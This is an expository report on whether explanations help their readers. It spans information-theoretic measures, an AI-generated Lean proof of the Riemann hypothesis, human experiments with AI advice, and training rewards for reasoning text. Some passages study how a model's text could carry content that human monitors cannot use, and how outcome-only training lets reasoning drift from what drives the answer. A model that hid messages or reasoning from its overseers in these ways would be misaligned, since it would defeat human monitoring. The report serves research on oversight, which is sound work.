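Few readers are paid by the logarithm of a probability. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the cost in bits with any payoff u. The class 𝒱 now contains decision rules d, which turn whatever the reader has into an action:

U_𝒱(X) = max over d in 𝒱 of E[ u(d[X], θ) ]

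I^u_𝒱(M → θ | X) = U_𝒱(X, M) − U_𝒱(X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is the value of information for a reader who already has X. Otherwise, a message may be worth nothing because no rule in 𝒱 can use it. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a message in French for readers who understand only English.

Their paper is about detecting content in a model's text that some readers can use and others can't. For that purpose they subtract the usable information for one class of readers, B, from that for another class, A:

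Δ(M) = I_A(M) − I_B(M)

They also divide the gap by I_A, which gives 1 − I_B / I_A, the share of A's gain that B does not get. The formula applies even when nobody has hidden anything, so it can serve as a general measure of how much a message's informativeness depends on its reader.

Suppose a model and a group of people answer the same questions, with no explanation, with a terse one, or with a plain one. These numbers are invented:

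| | No explanation | Terse | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| People's correct answers | 50% | 55% | 70% |

The terse text helps the model by 40 percentage points and the people by 5. The plain text helps the model by 35 points and the people by 20, which narrows the gap from 35 points to 15. A developer who tested only on the model would choose the terse text, which is 5 points better for the model but 15 points worse for the people.

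The gap compares gains, so it can be misleading without the scores. If the people had scored 95% both with and without the terse text, they would have shown none of the model's gain, even though they might have understood every word. The gap can also be negative, when a text helps people more than it helps a model that already scores well without it. As Anwar and colleagues point out, a weaker reader starts lower and so has more to gain.

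A positive gap also doesn't show that anyone intended it. Anwar and colleagues explain that B may simply be less capable than A. They suggest comparing A with several other readers of increasing ability, because a gap that persists with very capable readers is harder to attribute to a difference in ability. For human oversight, they propose using people as the fixed reference class. A text would then have a positive gap if it helped a model with a decision more than it helped people. The same text could have a different gap for each decision.

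### Epiplexity: structure that a limited reader can learn

The message "43" is enough to factor 2,021 but doesn't help with 2,491. The difference-of-squares trick works for both, since 2,491 is 50² − 3², or 47 × 53. Usable information about the factors of 2,021 doesn't measure how much the trick helps with other numbers.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much structure a reader with limited computing time can learn from data, without naming a question in advance. Imagine compressing the data D in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit T. The second part encodes whatever the program could not predict. Let P* be the program that makes the expected total length, |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(D) ], as short as possible. Then

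S_T(D) = |P*|

H_T(D) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(D) ]

The epiplexity, S_T, is the length of the best program, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T, measures the part that still looks random. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can. A repeating pattern of 0s and 1s is low in both. The output of a good pseudorandom generator comes from a short seed, but it looks like coin tosses to a reader without enough time to recover the seed.

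Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Roughly, they add up the gap between a network's prediction error during training and its final error. In one experiment, language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple updating rule. The models soon mastered one rule and made no progress on another. They kept improving on a third, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are about equally short to write down, so the structure the models learned came from running the rules.

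The order of the data matters too. Two primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games by putting the final position either after the moves or before them. With the position first, the games were harder for the models to predict, but the models learned more structure. They were better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles.

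Epiplexity thus captures how much a reader might learn and use elsewhere, which usable information for a single question leaves out. But as Finzi and colleagues stress, it ignores whether the structure matters for any particular task. It also doesn't account for payoffs. A long text full of learnable but irrelevant patterns would score well. The estimates also describe neural networks, and nobody has shown that people would learn the most from the same data.

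### A proof with 17 million lines

A mathematical proof is an extreme case of the puzzle, because a reader with unlimited computing power could derive any provable theorem from the axioms. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and came without a paper explaining the argument.

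A checking program takes a proof of a single formal statement, tests whether every step follows by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the proof. Without a proof, it would have to search for one, just as the slow reader had to search for 43. Replacing all the names in the proof with random strings would not change the result, so the checker doesn't need what makes a proof readable to a person.

A mathematician who runs the checker can learn that the theorem is true and rely on it in other work, but that takes more than seeing the program accept the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says to ask whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The formal statement can easily be wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version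 of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of about 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October, roughly 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that all four conditions held. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished compiling all 175,187 files the same day (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

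A reader's equipment matters as well as their knowledge. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend one with 96 processor cores. Most people will take someone else's word that such a check succeeded. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but says that doing so is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

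A mathematician who reads a proof hopes to learn why the theorem is true and which ideas might work on other problems. An unaided reader can learn very little of this from the Lean code. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

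Three proofs released on the same day show that knowing a theorem is true can be very different from understanding why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranks them by how "digested" they are. The proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow is readable. The one about the Navier–Stokes equations is technically readable but needs rewriting, and the one for the Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. All three have Lean versions, so a reader who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can treat them alike.

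### What mathematicians want from a proof

Many mathematicians in 2026 objected to proofs that people can't read. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and a commentator quoted by the account theHigherGeometer (2026) found that most of them, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release pollution. They argue that a proof becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people don't have enough attention to do this for so much text.

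In September, Tao (2026) raised a related worry about the Navier–Stokes problem. Solving it would do little for weather forecasting, and much of its value lay in the advances that work on it could lead to. A solution generated mainly by AI might settle the question but spoil the problem as a source of those advances. In this report's terms, a proof can be very useful for deciding whether a theorem is true without helping a reader much in deciding what to try next.

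Events in the weeks after Alpöge's release suggest that DeMillo and Lipton are too pessimistic in expecting unreadable proofs to stay unreadable. Within two days Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation that draws on that guide and on someone else's simplification of the Lean proof. Rubinstein's guide is much shorter than the code and leaves out a lot, but it is more useful to a mathematician who wants the ideas. The commentator on OpenAI's papers also mentions someone who asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got it.

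These readable accounts aren't yet complete proofs. Rubinstein's draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright, and Holtz doesn't derive one arithmetic bound. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. For now, a mathematician can get certainty from the code but only some of the ideas from the readable accounts.

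Relying on a written proof and its Lean code together is safe only if they contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI can change the argument when it translates a written proof into Lean. They found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Someone who trusted the written proof because the code had passed would be relying on a check of a different argument.

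### Nobody can write down the class of human readers

Usable information is only as well defined as the class 𝒱, and nobody can write that class down for people. For a model, a researcher can specify the weights, the prompt and a limit on how much it may write, and then run it thousands of times. A person's class depends on how much of their training they remember, how patient they are and what tools they have, so a mathematician belongs to a different class with Claude than with a pencil. The class may also change as the person learns while reading.

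One reply is that researchers can estimate usable information without writing down the class of decision rules, by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanation. They would have to fix a population, a time limit and a set of permitted tools, and assign people to the two groups at random. The estimate doesn't quite match the definition, which is based on the best rule in the class, not on how people decide.

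Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. A researcher would need about 1,600 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the terse text's improvement from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the plain text's improvement from 50% to 70% would take about 90 in each group. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become reliable as the sample grows, but their proof assumes a limit on how complex the predictors in 𝒱 can be. Nobody knows that limit for people, so a human study has to rely on random assignment and ordinary statistics.

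Poor testing can also distort the gap between models and people. Anwar and colleagues warn that prompting may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Tired or badly paid participants may also perform below their ability. The gap looks too big if a study underestimates what people gain, and too small if it underestimates what the model gains. Anwar and colleagues suggest using models that approximate human comprehension as stand-ins for people. This would be much cheaper, but researchers would first have to test the stand-ins against real people on the same decisions.

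Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls doctoral research in the 1980s that analysed what programmers said aloud while they worked on unfamiliar code, and hopes insights from software might carry over to proofs. Such studies could help explain why one text works better than another, because they show how people read, which scores alone don't reveal.

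## Can an informative explanation leave a person worse off?

A Bayesian reader is never worse off, on average, for receiving a message, but people don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. A true message can leave them worse off than no message, and a detailed message can leave them worse off than a vaguer one.

### Reacting too much or too little

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) illustrates both problems with one decision. A good state and a bad state are equally likely. A safe action yields 0 in either state. A risky action yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, so it is worth taking only when the probability of the good state is above 3/5. A reader with no message therefore takes the safe action and gets 0.

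Suppose a signal always sends "high" in the good state. In the bad state it sends "high" seven times out of nine and "low" the rest of the time. After "high", the correct probability of the good state is 9/16. That is still too low for the risky action, so a Bayesian reader plays safe. A reader who overreacts might move to 5/8 and take the risk, which has a true expected payoff of

20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16 = −1.875

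The signal is "high" eight times out of nine, so this reader loses about 1.67 on average, while a Bayesian would lose nothing from the same signal. Whitmeyer notes that for any reader who overreacts, there are decision problems with arbitrarily large losses.

Underreacting is safer, because a signal can't leave a reader worse off than having none if their belief always ends up somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior. The expected difference in payoff between two actions changes linearly with the belief. If the risky action looks worse than the safe one at the prior but better at the reader's belief, it must be better still at the correct posterior. So whenever this reader abandons the action they would have taken without a signal, the change is an improvement. Whitmeyer credits this result to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023).

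But a reader who underreacts can still be worse off with a finer signal than with a coarse one. Suppose the reader moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior and faces the same two actions.

| Signal | Message | How often it arrives | Correct probability of the good state | Reader's belief | True expected payoff of the risky action | Does the reader take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
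| Coarse | Low | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | −30 | No |
| Coarse | High | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Fine | Low | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | −30 | No |
| Fine | Middle | 1/3 | 5/8 | 9/16 | 1.25 | No |
| Fine | High | 1/3 | 7/8 | 11/16 | 13.75 | Yes |

This reader earns an average of 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 with the coarse signal, but only 1/3 × 13.75, or about 4.58, with the fine one, because the reader wrongly chooses the safe option after "middle". A Bayesian earns 5 with either signal.

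The reader would have trouble noticing the loss. Judged by the reader's own beliefs after each message, the fine signal is worth about 1.46 and the coarse one about 0.83, so a reader offered a choice would take the fine signal and earn less. Whitmeyer proves that readers who always move the same fraction of the way to the correct posterior never rate a more informative signal below a less informative one, even when the more informative one lowers their payoff. If asked, people could therefore say the extra detail was useful when it left them worse off.

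Whitmeyer's main theorem covers every rule that distorts the Bayesian posterior in a fixed way, so that the reader's belief depends only on what the correct belief would have been. Among these rules, Bayes' rule is the only one that meets two conditions:

- A signal that ranks higher in the Blackwell order never gives the reader a lower expected payoff, in any decision problem.
- If it ranks strictly higher, it gives the reader a higher expected payoff in at least one decision problem.

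Here the expected payoffs are the true ones, not the reader's own estimates. The second condition is needed because a person who ignores every message meets the first one, since more information can't hurt someone who never uses any. When there are only two states, readers who avoid extreme beliefs can also meet the first condition. Such a reader might treat any probability above 90% as 90% and any below 10% as 10%, and otherwise update correctly. Extra evidence that only raises the correct probability from 92% to 97% wouldn't change this reader's belief.

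Whitmeyer also constructs a different updating rule that meets both conditions, but anyone using it would have to interpret the same evidence differently depending on what other messages could have arrived. Few people are likely to do that in the required way.

The theorem shows that for almost any fixed distortion, there is some decision problem in which more information hurts. It doesn't imply that information usually harms people, and the underreacting reader in the table loses only 0.42 out of 5. Experiments are needed to find out how often people face such problems and how much they lose.

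### Telling loan specialists less

The coarse signal in the table is the fine signal with "middle" and "high" merged. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested the same kind of merging with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. The participants read simplified versions of real loan applications and decided which to approve, earning 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI model had scored each application.

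One group saw no score and another saw the full score. The other three learned only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theory favoured 50%, the point at which someone relying only on the AI should switch between denying and approving.

The 50% group was right 4 percentage points more often than the group with the full score, and 6 points more often than the group with no AI. It was also right more often than the groups with the other two cutoffs. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the full-score group and a perfect Bayesian reader, and the decisions took about 7% less time.

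Anyone with the full score can work out whether it is above 50%, so by Blackwell's theorem the full score is at least as useful to every Bayesian reader. The cutoff helps because people misjudge scores near the boundary. A specialist who sees the full score might turn down an applicant whose score slightly favours approval, just as Whitmeyer's reader chooses the safe option after "middle". If the specialist sees only that the score is above 50%, they can't distinguish it from much better scores, and approving becomes the natural choice.

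Some participants seem to have realised that the detail wasn't helping. When their choice affected what they would see, more than half chose either a yes-or-no signal or no AI help over the full score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus for it.

In this experiment, though, the specialists' own reading of an application had no predictive value beyond the AI's score. They would have done best by following the AI every time, and the cutoff made that easier. A doctor who has examined the patient may have information the AI lacks, and hiding the AI's degree of confidence would make it harder to combine that information with the AI's prediction. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for readers with their own information, but the experiment tested only the case where that information adds nothing.

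### Three values of an explanation

An explanation that the AI computed from facts the reader already has is harder to evaluate than the scores the loan specialists received, because it can only benefit the reader by helping them use those facts. Guo and colleagues separate how much such an explanation could help people from how much it actually does.

Let X be the available facts about a case. Let R be the best expected payoff of a perfect Bayesian reader who has whatever is in the brackets, and let A be the decisions that people make without the explanation. B is the average payoff that real people achieve. The three values are

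Theoretical value = R(X) − R(∅)

Human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A)

Behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

The theoretical value is the most that any reader could gain from the facts, compared with acting on the prior alone. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain missing from people's unaided judgment. R(A) is how well a perfect reader would do without seeing the case, knowing only the decisions people made about it. If that reader does almost as well as one who sees the facts, people have already used most of the useful information in them, and an explanation can add little. The behavioural value is the measured effect on real people.

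The first two values don't depend on which explanation people receive, so Guo and colleagues also calculate R(A, Z) − R(A) to compare explanations. This is how much an explanation, Z, would add for a perfect reader who already has people's unaided decisions, A.

They applied this to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had plenty of room to improve. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and most of the explanations could add almost nothing to the decisions people were already making.

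| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlights on the words that influenced the AI | +10 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlights on random words | +7 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds, one of them written by experts | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | The same four kinds | −2 to 0 |

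Guo and colleagues point out that their calculation would have predicted the failure on product reviews before anyone ran the study. Testing a few people without explanations is a much cheaper way to find this out than running a full experiment.

The random highlights produced most of the 10-point gain even though they contain no information about why a review might be deceptive, so it is hard to call that gain understanding. Perhaps the highlights just made people more willing to accept the AI's prediction. The behavioural value correctly counts this as a benefit, since people did make better decisions, but the same willingness would do harm whenever the prediction was wrong.

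Extra detail can also help an imperfect reader. In another application, Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as a stand-in for people. The model judged whether a classifier's training data included toxic comments from a list of the internal features that mattered most to the classifier's output. For a perfect reader, the benefit levelled off after three features. Qwen's accuracy kept rising, and with five features it was 4 points higher than with none. People might not respond the same way, and the loan specialists did better with less detail.

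### More compliance without better decisions

MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose, receives far more applications than its experts can read closely. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. Screeners passed or failed each entry against five criteria, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per entry.

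Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the same recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time when they worked alone, 73% when they saw only its recommendation, and 75% when they also saw the rationale.

The effect was larger than average when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria. Of the unaided screeners, 24% failed such an entry, compared with about 44% of those who saw only the recommendation and about 56% of those who also saw a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or gave objective grounds for failure. Screeners seem to have been easiest to persuade when they had little to check the rationale against.

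The team judged decision quality against an independent expert panel. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version covering 3,002 decisions, reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no help, but that rationales were no better than bare recommendations. The newest version, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), concludes that bare recommendations improve decision quality and narrative explanations do not. Screeners given rationales rejected more entries that the panel would have advanced, and overruled GPT-4 less often when it was wrong.

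An expert panel isn't an objective standard, particularly on subjective criteria, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The time limit may also matter, since two and a half minutes is not long to read an application, let alone check an argument about it. When GPT-4 gave objective grounds for failure together with a rationale, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it, which weakly suggests that more effort helps. But screeners chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may have been more sceptical to begin with.

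Making the text more convincing doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), another large experiment, varied how persuasive the explanations were. People relied on the AI's predictions somewhat more when given a narrative, but at every level of persuasiveness their accuracy was about the same as with predictions alone. Some early evidence suggested that the most persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

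MIT Solve has nevertheless found AI screening worth using. In its white paper on generative AI in philanthropy, it reports that its tool halved screening time in 2025, when it received more than 2,900 applications, and that novice reviewers benefited most from AI help. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. The tool's recommendations could therefore be useful even if its rationales do harm.

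### When the advice is wrong

If an explanation mainly makes people follow advice more often, it should help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each, with five possible medications per case. Students divided 100 percentage points among the medications, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

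The advice was either a single recommendation or the top two medications with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Half the students in each group also saw GPT-4o's medical reasoning.

| Cases | Effect of adding an explanation on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI right | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | −4.9 |
| AI wrong, single recommendation | −3.1 |
| AI wrong, two medications with probabilities | −6.6 |
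| All cases | +3.3 |

Explanations did about twice as much harm when students also saw a probability, though the probability might have been expected to make them more cautious. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a bare "70%" leaves a reader in some doubt, which a fluent argument for the first choice then removes without good reason.

They describe the overall result as a paradox of transparency, but the students benefited on average, because GPT-4o was right in nearly three cases out of four. If the effects stayed at +6.3 and −4.9, explanations would lower average accuracy only if the AI was right less than 44% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model. A stronger one would be right more often, which favours explanations, but its mistakes might also be more convincing.

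Khanna and colleagues trace the harm to how students judged the AI's reliability. GPT-4o produces an explanation from the details of the case, without access to the correct answer, so a wrong recommendation can come with reasoning as fluent as a right one, and students treated that fluency as evidence that the advice was right. The AI's real accuracy was 73%, but with explanations, students changed their beliefs as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. This difference suggests that students could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. But explanations increased the influence of wrong advice more than that of right advice, which made the two harder to tell apart.

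A small overestimate of an AI's accuracy can change a decision. Suppose a student is 75% sure that one of two medications is right, and the AI recommends the other. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the student should still be about 53% sure of the original choice and stick with it. A student who treats the AI as 79% accurate ends up only 44% sure and switches. Whitmeyer's reader loses 1.67 points through the same kind of overreaction.

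Explanations did the most harm to capable students who were appropriately unsure of themselves. They lowered these students' accuracy by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, compared with a gain of 3.6 points. If that gain applies to cases where the AI was right, as the paper's benefit-to-harm ratio of 0.29 implies, explanations lowered this group's accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, and would have raised it only if the AI had been right more than about 77% of the time. Weaker students who were overconfident gained 9.9 points.

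Explaining only some recommendations may therefore be better. Khanna and colleagues calculate that showing explanations only when the AI is most confident would achieve 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% for always showing them. They derived these figures from the experiment's results and did not test the policy on new students.

Explanations may leave practising doctors worse off too. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions may have done more harm than good in some situations.

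### Where explanations have helped

Explanations helped on the hotel reviews and, on average, with the prescriptions. In both tasks people had a lot of room to improve, much more than on the product reviews. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement overall, so the successes are probably not typical.

In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that explanations made participants' decisions more accurate by complementing their private information, a benefit that doesn't depend on people trusting the AI more. For example, a loan officer who learns that a score leaves out a borrower's new job knows to adjust for it. An officer who sees only the score can't tell whether the AI has already counted the job. But Chan's participants undervalued the explanations because they failed to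 think through how they would use each possible one. Whitmeyer's underreacting reader, by contrast, overrates the finer signal.

In Chan's main experiment, participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, and participants who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation that maximised profit. The explanation left them worse off in terms of profit. But overriding may have been the better decision for a lender who also wants to avoid discrimination, so the value of the explanation depends on which payoffs the researcher counts. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which Chan interprets as wilful ignorance.

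How hard an explanation is to check also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation took as much effort as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. Someone given 43 as a factor of 2,021 can check it with one division, but there is no similarly quick way to check a paragraph arguing that a health project lacks promise. Explanations should protect people from bad advice best when checking them is much easier than doing the task.

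Explanations may also teach people something they can use later. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants chose the best exercise for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. They did five tasks alone, then 14 under one of five conditions (four of which included AI help), then five more alone. As the title indicates, explanations that anticipated people's misconceptions could improve their decision-making skills. The main results from the screening, loan and prescription experiments cover decisions made with the AI's advice, so they would not show whether anyone had learned to decide better without it.

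## What does training produce when the reader is a model?

A developer can run a model reader millions of times during training, which would be impossible with people. So when training rewards a text for helping its reader succeed, that reader is usually a model. It may be the model that wrote the text, a student model that learns from it, or another model that has to finish the problem.

### Rewarding only the correct answer

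Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe the scores that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. An attempt got 1 for a correct answer in the required format, −0.5 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for bad formatting. The strength of the push towards each attempt depends on how it compares with the others:

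advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A clear derivation and a page of private shorthand get the same advantage if both end in the right answer, because the reasoning text affects the score only through its effect on the model that wrote it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much the text affected the model's own answer by cutting the text off early and forcing an answer. If the answer was already settled, the rest of the text had no effect on it. They also tested whether the text was sufficient for an outside reader to work out the answer. They deleted the answer from the text and gave the text to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the original question and once without. The text counted as sufficient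 if both replies agreed.

Importance to the author fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On a task about rearranging grids of numbers, the text often shrank to a vague plan even though accuracy could improve. Where both measures ended low, a copy of the model trained to answer with no reasoning text did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

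A 3-billion-parameter model doing puzzles it can solve without written reasoning may not be typical. Korbak and colleagues argue that on harder problems, a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. But that only ensures that the text is useful to the model that wrote it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and gave the first 70% of each of its solutions to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to finish. Late in training, the smaller model succeeded less often, while the larger model's own accuracy held steady.

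Lee and colleagues then added a reward for partial solutions. They cut each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and rewarded the author model if the other model could finish it correctly. This reward had ten times the weight of the one for the author model's own correct answer. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the author model's accuracy was 77.0%, against 76.2% with ordinary training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised these figures to 84.2% and 82.2%. When the other model was a Llama model of similar size, the author model scored 74.0%, or 82.0% with the most common of 64 answers, so the benefit depended on which model was the reader.

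### Teachers that already know the solution

Developers often use one model's reasoning text to train another, a practice called distillation. The text that best helps a model solve a problem may not be the best text for training another model. Cetin and colleagues therefore give a teacher model both the question and the solution, and ask it only for an explanation that connects them. The teacher's reward depends on how a student model responds to the explanation.

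Let q be the question, s the solution and e the explanation. P_S(s | q, e) stands for the probabilities that the student assigns to the known solution, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after reading the question and explanation. The first reward term is

r₁ = avg log P_S(s | q, e) + α min log P_S(s | q, e)

where the average and the minimum are over the solution's tokens. Suppose the solution has two tokens. After one explanation, the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and after another, 0.9 and 0.8. With α = 0.01, the value in the experiments, r₁ is about −1.52 for the first explanation and −0.17 for the second. The student doesn't have to produce the solution, because any rise in its probability increases the reward. A teacher can therefore learn from problems that neither model could solve unaided. The minimum adds a small penalty if even one token of the solution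 remains improbable.

The average in r₁ is the loss used to define usable information, apart from its sign and scale, but with one particular student in place of the best reader in a class. The term favours explanations that give that student as much usable information about the solution as possible.

An explanation could do very well on r₁ by repeating the solution. The student would then predict this solution but learn nothing useful for other problems, just as "43" helps with 2,021 but not with 2,491. The second term penalises steps that are natural only for a model that has seen the solution:

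r₂ = avg D( P_T(e | q, s) ‖ P_S(e | q) ) + α max D( P_T(e | q, s) ‖ P_S(e | q) )

P_T is the teacher's probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and large when the student finds the teacher's likely choices very improbable. The average and maximum are over the explanation's tokens. At each one, the teacher has the solution, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. An opening "43" is likely for the teacher but a surprise to the student. After a few lines of suitable working, it is likely for both. The total reward is

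r = r₁ − λ r₂

with λ = 3. The penalty could also discourage a valuable step that the student would not have expected, such as writing 2,021 as 45² − 2². The maximum in r₂ keeps a teacher from hiding one baffling step in a long, easy explanation.

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, then used its explanations to train new students. They compared these with students trained on cleaned-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The students then solved new problems without being given any explanation. The table gives their average score on three mathematics and science tests.

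| Student | Before training | Trained on R1's reasoning | Trained on the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

Some of these leads are small. On one test, which has only 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter student trained on all the explanations solved one more problem than its rival. An experiment by Cetin and colleagues gives better evidence for the reward. They generated 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students, one on each rank. The correlation between rank and the student's later performance was over 0.89.

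The reward measures how well a student predicts one solution with the explanation in front of it, but it also tracks what students retain. However, all the students were Qwen models, as were the teacher and the student used for the reward. R1's low-reward texts often suggested using a calculator or included humorous asides. A person might find the calculator suggestion useful and might not mind the asides.

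### Making the text carry everything

A model that can still see the question when it answers may ignore its own reasoning text. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, prevent this by hiding the question at that stage. They call the method Markovian because the answer depends on the past only through the current state, which here is the reasoning text. For an answer a and a reasoning text e, the reward is

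R = ln P(a | e) − ln P₀(a | e₀)

where P₀ and e₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model. The text earns a reward by making the correct answer more probable than the original model's text did. If training succeeds completely, seeing the question again adds nothing for this reader.

Training with the question hidden raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%. Similar training with the question left visible raised it to 63.3%. Hiding the question lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points across five tests, though by 13 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When adding fifteen numbers, the untrained model listed them and gave a wrong total. After training, it wrote out the running totals, which a person can check.

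Viteri and colleagues then gave Llama's texts to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. As Llama's training progressed, all three assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers. GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated private code, so this is good evidence that Llama was using ordinary language. It is weaker evidence that the other models followed the reasoning, because a text that states the answer would also raise its probability. Llama could also have found the answer first and written a plausible derivation afterwards. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it faithfully shows how Llama reached it, and they leave tests with people to future work.

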